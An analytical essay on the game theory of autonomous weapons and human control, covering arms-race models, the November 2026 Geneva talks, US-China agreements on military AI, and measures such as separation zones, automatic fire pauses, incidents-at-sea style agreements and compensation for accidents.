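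Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. They say that major powers have held back partly because they fear horrific mistakes or accidental escalation, and that partial progress on safety might convince governments the weapons are ready while substantial risks remain. That is plausible, but cost, law and immature technology could also explain why governments held back. If fear of accidents was not the reason, reducing that fear would not end their restraint.

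### When a worse disaster deters nobody

In David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, making the disaster much worse does not slow the race. Suppose that deploying a technology costs 1 and the technology has an even chance of working. If it works, the first state to deploy it wins the whole prize, and if it fails, both states suffer. Going first is better than letting the rival go first if the prize is worth more than 2, however bad the disaster would be. But a state can expect to gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 12 when the disaster costs 10, or more than 102 when it costs 100.

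Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region" because states in it rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the disaster is ten times worse, the region widens from 2–12 to 2–102.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2025, according to Tan. In their model of the race to build artificial general intelligence, mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first, much as *a* must exceed *g* for autonomous weapons. The models differ mainly in what a state expects of its rival. Abraham and colleagues model the decision before the race begins, when each side might still hold back. Tan models a race already under way, in which a state expects its rival to deploy even if it waits, so waiting makes it no safer.

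Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits can expect to survive as long as both sides can retaliate. In that case, a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. Two governments considering autonomous weapons could be in either position. If each still thinks the other may keep human control, a greater danger gives both a reason to hold back. If neither thinks so any longer, they may be in Tan's race.

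### What armed forces believe about the danger

A government acts on the risk it perceives, which may be far from the real one. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that new technologies tend to go through "hype periods", when people think the technology works better than it does and stop looking for its mistakes. As it improves, there may be "trust gaps", when it works better than people believe. The aim is calibration, where belief matches performance.

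Suppose the gain from deploying alone is 2 and the true accident cost is 3.1. During a hype period, a government that underestimates this cost by half, at 1.55, deploys. Years later, better software has cut the true cost to 1.1, but after several accidents the government overestimates it at 2.2 and keeps human control if it expects its rival to do the same. These errors do not cancel out, because the government trusts the weapons most when they are least reliable. Even after the government becomes cautious, a rival still in its own hype period will not show restraint.

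Horowitz, writing mainly about AI in nuclear forces, says the evidence on how militaries will use it there is nascent at best. Armed forces are often conservative about new technology, which could shorten or prevent a period of hype. He also thinks their choices will depend fundamentally on how confident they are in their second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack. A state sure it could retaliate has less reason to take risks with fast machines. If the same is true of conventional weapons, fear of being caught defenceless could matter more than any opinion about the technology.

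Competition can also distort how governments estimate the risk. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argues that countries are not in an AI arms race, citing a rough estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. But he worries that governments that believe they are in a race will cut corners on testing.

His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. Four crashes during development killed 30 people, and the Pentagon continued the programme. Its manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they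 could.

No rival was about to field a better Osprey, so the case shows that a military may cut corners even without a race. It is less clear that officials knowingly accepted the danger. Scharre points out that nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology in advance, and that pressure can distort how organisations perceive risk. A defence ministry might sincerely report a low risk of accidents because it had skipped the tests that would have shown otherwise.

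Armed forces also tolerate accidents that a civilian employer would not. From 2006 to 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, which Scharre calls "business as usual". This suggests that the direct loss of crews and equipment will do little to restrain a military. But those accidents mostly harmed the military's own people, and a navy that accepts crashes in training may still fear sinking a nuclear power's frigate.

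Other incentives favour caution. Commanders want reliable weapons and forces they can control, and military specifications often make equipment tougher than its commercial equivalent. But in 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". He recognised the danger of bad decisions but still treated being slower as a threat.

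Each side may also believe that its own weapons are the safe ones. In 2021 a US national commission on AI predicted that Russia and China would probably field systems tested less rigorously than comparable American ones. That may be right, but a government that thinks accidents come mainly from the other side's weapons will give a low estimate of *a*, the harm to a side that deploys alone. If the true value is 3 for both rivals and each estimates its own at 1.5, each will deploy against a restrained rival when the gain is 2, even though it considers autonomous weapons dangerous.

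### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments rarely publish their estimates of accident costs, so the evidence has to come from their behaviour. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Government experts will spend the next two years developing an instrument and must also recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

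About 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press. The conference's president said the conference settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations would not accept even "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

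Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegation had looked for a text that everyone could accept, according to the Romanian channel Antena 3 in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. The United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, that governments can update non-binding rules faster, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians, according to a *Newsweek* report relayed by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.

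One reading is that Washington and Moscow think accidents would do them little harm. A treaty should appeal to a government in a stag hunt even if the penalties are weak, because it gives each side a reason to expect restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would want a treaty only if it could catch and punish cheating. Outright opposition best fits a government that would rather both sides have autonomous weapons than neither.

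A government that greatly feared accidents might still oppose a binding treaty because it expected its rival to sign and then cheat, because the rules might cover air defences it relies on, or because it dislikes binding treaties in general. Russia is also at war and may already be using such weapons. Suppose, to use invented figures, that governments worried about accidents would oppose a treaty 60% of the time and other governments 90% of the time. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a government was worried would still see a 40% chance after it opposed the treaty, so a refusal may reveal little about whether a government fears accidents.

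The evidence is weaker still because the Geneva talks are largely about civilians and the law of war. The United States claims that autonomy can protect civilians, but even if it can, that does not show whether two fleets of drones would start a fight that neither government wanted.

Support for a treaty is also hard to interpret. The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, so a government that expects Russia to block binding rules can endorse them without expecting to be bound. Antena 3 lists China and Iran among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China may sincerely fear accidents, or it may have seen that it would not be bound. Many of the other supporters have no autonomous weapons to give up and no rival that is about to field them.

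### A minister's prisoner's dilemma

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He added that Russia and China were moving fast, which made it urgent both to develop AI and to work on using it responsibly.

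His description fits a stag hunt equally well, since he did not say whether governments would still deploy if they were sure their adversaries would not. His remark is fairly good evidence that at least one government sees unrestricted competition as harmful, but not that the harm exceeds the gain from deploying alone.

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed its 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The number of signatories later rose to 40, but more than 60 countries had endorsed the document from the previous summit, held in Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Neither the United States nor China signed this time.

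The fall might mean that governments had become less worried about military AI or more worried about falling behind. It might also have little to do with AI. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

### Human control by presidential agreement

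The United States and China have been more willing to agree on human control when nuclear weapons are involved. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz cites this as a sign that even these two rivals share an interest in avoiding a war neither intends.

That is probably right, but they may have given up very little by agreeing. A state whose nuclear forces can survive an attack has time to decide, so it gains little from letting software launch them. Suppose that gain is worth 0.1 a year and an accidental nuclear war would be a loss of 100,000. Automation would then not be worth choosing if it raised the yearly chance of such a war by more than one in a million. For the autonomous weapons in the earlier example, the limit was one in 500. Two governments could therefore give serious weight to accidents in both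 cases and still keep human control only over nuclear weapons. Two governments that had never planned to automate a nuclear launch could also have made the same statement to improve relations.

Xi and President Donald Trump later discussed military AI more broadly. In September 2026, their governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Governments have little reason to prepare for incidents they consider harmless, so the agreement suggests that both see some cost in them. But the channel doesn't require either side to give up weapons. Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China by at least a year. He was talking about AI in general, but if he values a lead that highly, he may also put a high value on the United States being the only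 side with autonomous weapons.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more loosely, saying he wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

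This is the closest the two rivals have come to endorsing mutual human control, and Bessent insisted that their competition over AI would not affect it. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. If a person orders a patrol and autonomous drones then choose what to shoot, a human has still been involved in launching the operation. A patrol that accidentally shot down a rival's drone would hardly count as a major operation until the fighting had spread.

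## Whether the cost can be cut without keeping humans in control

Governments have ways to prevent accidental clashes other than having a person control every shot. They can keep their drones apart, limit how long each one flies, or agree on what to do after a mistake. If such measures prevent most clashes and have fewer drawbacks than giving up autonomy, the shared danger is a reason to adopt them rather than keep human control.

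Only the cost that remains after the precautions counts in favour of human control. When its rival holds back, a government does better to hold back too only if

remaining accident cost + military value lost to the precautions > *g*,

where *g* is the gain from being the only autonomous side. Suppose accidents would cost a lone deployer 3 and the gain is 2, so the government would rather hold back. A buffer zone then cuts the accident cost to 0.5 and makes the weapons slightly less useful, a loss of 0.2. The total is now 0.7, so the government deploys.

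How much a measure saves depends on which part of the cost it lowers. In the simple model used earlier, the yearly cost is *N* × *p* × (*D* + *q* × *W*). Suppose there are 100 encounters a year (*N*), each with a one in 1,000 added chance of an unintended engagement (*p*). If an engagement causes a direct loss of 1 (*D*) and has a 2.9% chance (*q*) of escalating to a war that causes a loss of 1,000 (*W*), the yearly cost is 3.

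| Quantity halved | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Encounters (*N*) | 1.5 |
| Added chance of an engagement (*p*) | 1.5 |
| Direct loss (*D*) | 2.95 |
| Chance of escalation (*q*) | 1.55 |

These numbers are invented, but a measure that only saves equipment will do little to reduce the cost when most of it comes from the danger of war.

### Keeping the weapons apart

A separation zone lowers the number of encounters. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggest in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that states could declare some areas off limits to autonomous systems, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes and waters that two countries claim. A zone also gives people time to respond. A drone flying at 50 metres per second needs four minutes to cross a 12-kilometre zone, long enough for an officer to notice it and phone the other side. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres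 per second crosses the same zone in 12 seconds, which is too short for that call.

But clashes are most likely where two countries disagree about who owns an area, and a government may think that withdrawing its drones would weaken its claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect zones to work best where both sides already accept that an area is in dispute and have other arrangements for keeping their forces apart. Jamming can also throw off a drone's navigation and cause it to stray into a zone. The rival is more likely to treat a stray drone as an attacker once a zone exists, so zones may reduce the number of encounters while making each one more dangerous.

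A government can limit where and for how long its weapons operate without its rival's agreement. If a drone with no radio link can fly for eight hours and the two sides agree on a ceasefire one hour into its flight, it may go on attacking for seven more. If it has to return home after 30 minutes, the ceasefire is at risk for half an hour at most. Armies had this problem long before drones. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because they had not heard that negotiators in Europe had signed a peace treaty.

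Time limits reduce encounters by keeping fewer weapons in the air, and they cap the damage from a single software fault. But they waste the endurance that made the weapon attractive, so a government will want to relax them in a crisis. Very tight limits are a form of human control, because the officer who sets them has approved a small set of engagements.

### Stopping an exchange of fire

If autonomous weapons need a person's approval to return fire, one mistaken shot cannot set off an automatic exchange. One side can lower the chance of escalation by adopting this rule alone, because an automatic exchange requires both sides to return fire without approval. The rule does not prevent the first shot, though, and it lets a rival destroy drones one at a time at little risk.

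Horowitz and Scharre discuss nearly the opposite rule, a "shoot-second posture". As in Leys's proposal, an autonomous ship or aircraft fires only after it has been attacked, but here its owner also announces this in advance. If every country did the same, no weapon would fire first, so the rule lowers the chance of an unintended engagement. It also discourages deliberate attacks on drones. It fails when a sensor falsely reports a shot, because the weapon then fires the first real shot, and the rival's weapons fire back under the same rule. A government could close this gap by adopting both rules, but its weapons would then need human approval for every shot, which means keeping humans in control.

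Rules of this kind also fail when obeying them is dangerous. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare required a warship to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew. Submarines could do this only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule requiring a drone swarm to absorb the first salvo would be similarly dangerous to obey.

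A milder option is an automatic pause, like the one that halted trading in Chicago in 2010. A weapon's software could suspend fire for ten minutes once the two sides have exchanged 15 shots, unless an officer overrides it. If an exchange begins with one shot, and every ten seconds the two sides fire twice as many shots as the time before, the pause would start after 30 seconds. Without it, they would have fired 127 shots by the end of the first minute.

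A government can pause only its own weapons, but that is enough to end a purely accidental clash, because the rival's weapons soon have nothing to respond to. If the rival keeps firing anyway, the attack is probably deliberate, and the side that paused has lost some drones in finding this out. Its losses could be heavy, however, if an enemy that knew the rule used decoys to trigger the pause and then attacked during it.

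### Marking a weapon as autonomous

A country could use paint, lights, flags or a radio signal to show that a weapon is autonomous. A captain who knows that nobody is steering an approaching boat may keep further away, which lowers the chance of an engagement. If the boat shoots at him, he has reason to suspect a fault, which lowers the chance of escalation.

Horowitz and Scharre compare a light that signals "autonomous" with a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. The pilot's signal is credible because the missiles are visible. The light doesn't prove that a drone is autonomous, since an operator can switch it on while flying the drone himself, and he may want to if he plans to blame the software. The light's meaning is also unclear for a weapon with several modes. Operators have sometimes misunderstood how autonomous their own systems were, and an outsider would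 know less. They warn that a signal the rival trusts but misunderstands could be worse than no signal.

Marks might also attract fire, because a light showing that a vessel has no crew tells a rival that sinking it will kill nobody.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The closest precedent for rules between rival forces is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after talks that had begun in 1967. Their warships had been shadowing and harassing each other, and both governments worried that a collision could escalate.

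*Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age* (Szarejko and Arquilla, 2021) describes how the agreement worked. Ships manoeuvring near each other had to use accepted international signals, and each side had to warn surface ships when its submarines were exercising nearby. The two sides reported accidents through the naval attachés in their capitals, and delegations met every year to review how well both were following the rules. The agreement also forbade ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. That rule would be especially useful for autonomous weapons, whose software might mistake the aiming for the start of an attack.

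Horowitz and Scharre are sensibly cautious in referring to the agreement's "perceived success" in reducing the danger of escalation. Washington and Moscow also signed their first agreements limiting strategic nuclear weapons in 1972, while relations between them were improving. Even a sharp fall in incidents after that year would not show that the rules had caused it, because the two governments might have told their captains to keep their distance anyway. The rules also could not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed, though nobody fired.

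Similar agreements elsewhere have had mixed results. The United States and China have had a maritime safety agreement since 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014, yet incidents have continued. Border agreements between India and China did not prevent fighting in the Himalayas in 2020, but both armies generally avoided firearms, as they had promised in 1996 and 2005. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced deaths. In the model's terms, the border agreements lowered the direct loss and perhaps the chance of escalation, without preventing the engagement.

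### An agreement for autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same pattern. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other forces. Governments would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult each other about incidents, perhaps through a hotline. The agreement need not be legally binding, as long as each side knows what to expect.

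They also draw on prize law, which governed European warships and privateers for centuries. Those ships spent long periods out of touch with their governments, as autonomous weapons may, so they needed rules set in advance on which vessels they could attack and how. Ideally, breaking a rule would also hurt whoever broke it. For example, an army that kills soldiers who surrender gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end.

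Rules about behaviour are easier to check than limits on programming, because a rival can see whether a drone keeps its distance but cannot inspect the drone's code. The check is less reliable for wartime, when a side may switch to more aggressive software.

The idea has drawn some interest in China. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called in 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and he too cited the 1972 agreement. Horowitz renewed the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and suggested building on the two countries' talks about maritime incidents.

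Those talks have already failed once under political pressure. They stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The channel was unavailable for 20 months, and an accident would be most dangerous during tension over Taiwan. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two militaries met again in Shanghai in November 2026 and reviewed the past year's encounters.

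### The US–China channel since September 2026

The new US-China channel for AI incidents may not cover weapons. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council announced a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and neither defines an incident.

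The experts interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had civilian software in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent that broke into websites in either country would probably trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side warns the other.

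Little is known about how the channel operates. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of AI talks would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether the talks produced anything.

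The two presidents' other promises are just as vague. After they met in Shenzhen, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what these would be, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes their agreement to keep people involved in major military operations. In the same report, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war are still lacking. Without them, the two governments will struggle to decide which errors call for a warning.

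A clash between drones might fit better under a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. China and the US also agreed in September to sign that memorandum, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It was still unfinished in November, and differing views within the US administration had slowed it, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

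Even a good hotline only helps leaders, who need minutes or hours to use it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the weapons escalate a clash by themselves, and a 2% chance that leaders escalate it if the weapons have not. The total chance of escalation is then about 3%. A hotline that always calmed the leaders would reduce it to 1% but no lower, because it can't stop the weapons from escalating by themselves.

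### When a government blames the machine

A hotline is also of little use if the government on the other end doesn't believe what it hears. On 9 March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan, killing nobody. Two days later India expressed regret and said that a technical malfunction during maintenance had launched the missile. Pakistan was not satisfied and asked for a joint investigation, but it did not retaliate. India's explanation later changed. In August it dismissed three officers after an inquiry found them responsible for departing from procedure.

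International law lets an injured state demand reparation instead of retaliating. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility, a state that breaks an international obligation owes reparation, and its armed forces' conduct counts as its own, so a government cannot pass responsibility to its software. Lawyers have not settled whether a state breaks the law if it uses force because it honestly and reasonably, but wrongly, believes it is under attack. A state can plead that an unforeseen event beyond its control was to blame, but the plea fails if the state helped cause the event or accepted the risk of it. A government has arguably done both if it sends weapons it cannot fully predict into a disputed area.

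Reparation can come too late to calm a crisis. The United States expressed regret soon after the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655 in 1988, but it did not settle with Iran until 1996, when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. To calm a crisis that lasts a week, a government would have to promise compensation before any accident or offer it within hours of one.

Szarejko and Arquilla, writing about accidents in cyberspace, point out that the injured state may reject a claim of accident even if it is true. At sea, it was usually clear which ships were involved and who was at fault. With an autonomous weapon, even a full recording of the attack may not show whether anyone intended it.

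Calling an attack an accident proves little by itself, because a government that attacked deliberately would say the same. Suppose the injured state thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack was an accident. If every government whose weapon malfunctioned would make this claim, and so would 80% of deliberate attackers, the claim raises that chance only to 56%. Grounding the remaining drones would be more persuasive, since a deliberate attacker probably needs them. If 90% of governments whose weapons malfunctioned would do this but only 10% of deliberate attackers would, it would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. Handing over the weapon's logs could also help, but it would show the rival how the weapon chooses its targets.

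### What cheaper accidents do to the game

Reducing the cost of accidents can make human control harder to sustain. In the earlier example, with *g* and *x* (the loss from being the only restrained side) both at 2, halving the accident cost from 3 to 1.5 turned a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides then deploy autonomous weapons, so each encounter is safer, but many more encounters involve these weapons.

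A smaller improvement can also make restraint harder to sustain. If the costs fall only to 2.2, the game is still a stag hunt, but each side needs to be 91% confident in the other's restraint, up from 67%. A measure's effect also depends on whose losses it reduces. In the table, *a* is the accident cost to a side that deploys alone, *h* is the cost to its restrained rival, and *b* is the cost to each side when both deploy.

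| Measure | *a* | *h* | *b* | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | Stag hunt | 67% |
| Halves every cost | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| Halves the cost only when both sides deploy | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | Stag hunt | 78% |
| A lone deployer pays its rival 1 in compensation | 4 | 2 | 3 | Stag hunt | 33% |

Compensation encourages human control the most, even though it prevents no accidents here, because it moves the loss from the side that kept humans in control to the side that deployed autonomous weapons. If both sides deploy them, the payments roughly cancel out. Compensation works only for losses that a government can pay for, which excludes most of the cost of a war. If prompt payment also made war less likely, it would lower all three costs and could bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

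Whether the measures reduce total harm depends on what the rivals would have done without them. Let *t* be the chance that both would have kept human control, and assume that otherwise both would have deployed autonomous weapons. Each side's expected accident cost without the measures is then (1 − *t*) × 3. With the measures, both deploy and the cost is 1.5, so harm falls only if *t* is below 50%. More generally, the measures must cut the accident cost of deployment by a larger percentage than *t*. If safer weapons also led both sides to fly more patrols (a case of risk compensation), raising the cost from 1.5 to 1.8, *t* would have to be below 40%.

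The governments also lose the other benefits of mutual restraint. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both keep human control, −1 if both deploy without the measures and 0.5 if both deploy with them. On average, the measures benefit them only if *t* is below 37.5%.

There is little evidence that fear of accidents now holds governments back, so *t* is probably low for many rivals. For two armies already at war and close to deploying autonomous weapons, *t* may be almost zero, in which case nearly any measure that works will reduce harm. The measures are most likely to backfire between rivals that could deploy the weapons but are still holding back because they find them frightening.

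### Someone to stop the weapons

Defenders of human control can reply that many of these measures need a person who can still stop the weapons. After an automatic pause, somebody has to decide whether to resume firing. An officer who learns over a hotline that a clash was a mistake has to be able to send orders to the drones. A government also cannot prove its good faith by grounding its drones if they are flying without a radio link.

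The reply is right about those measures, but it supports something weaker than human control. An officer who can recall a fleet has not approved each engagement, and the first shots may come before the officer knows anything is wrong. Time limits and rules against firing first work without the officer once the weapon is in the air.

A reliable recall would still change the game, because a drone needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact. If it carries on, nobody can recall it while the enemy is jamming. If it goes home, the enemy can drive it off by jamming, and autonomy loses much of its military value. Suppose this second rule cuts *g* and *x* from 2 to 1. Accident costs of 1.5 then exceed the gain again, and the game is once more a stag hunt. Each rival could test the other's compliance, at least in peacetime, by jamming a patrol and watching whether it turned back.
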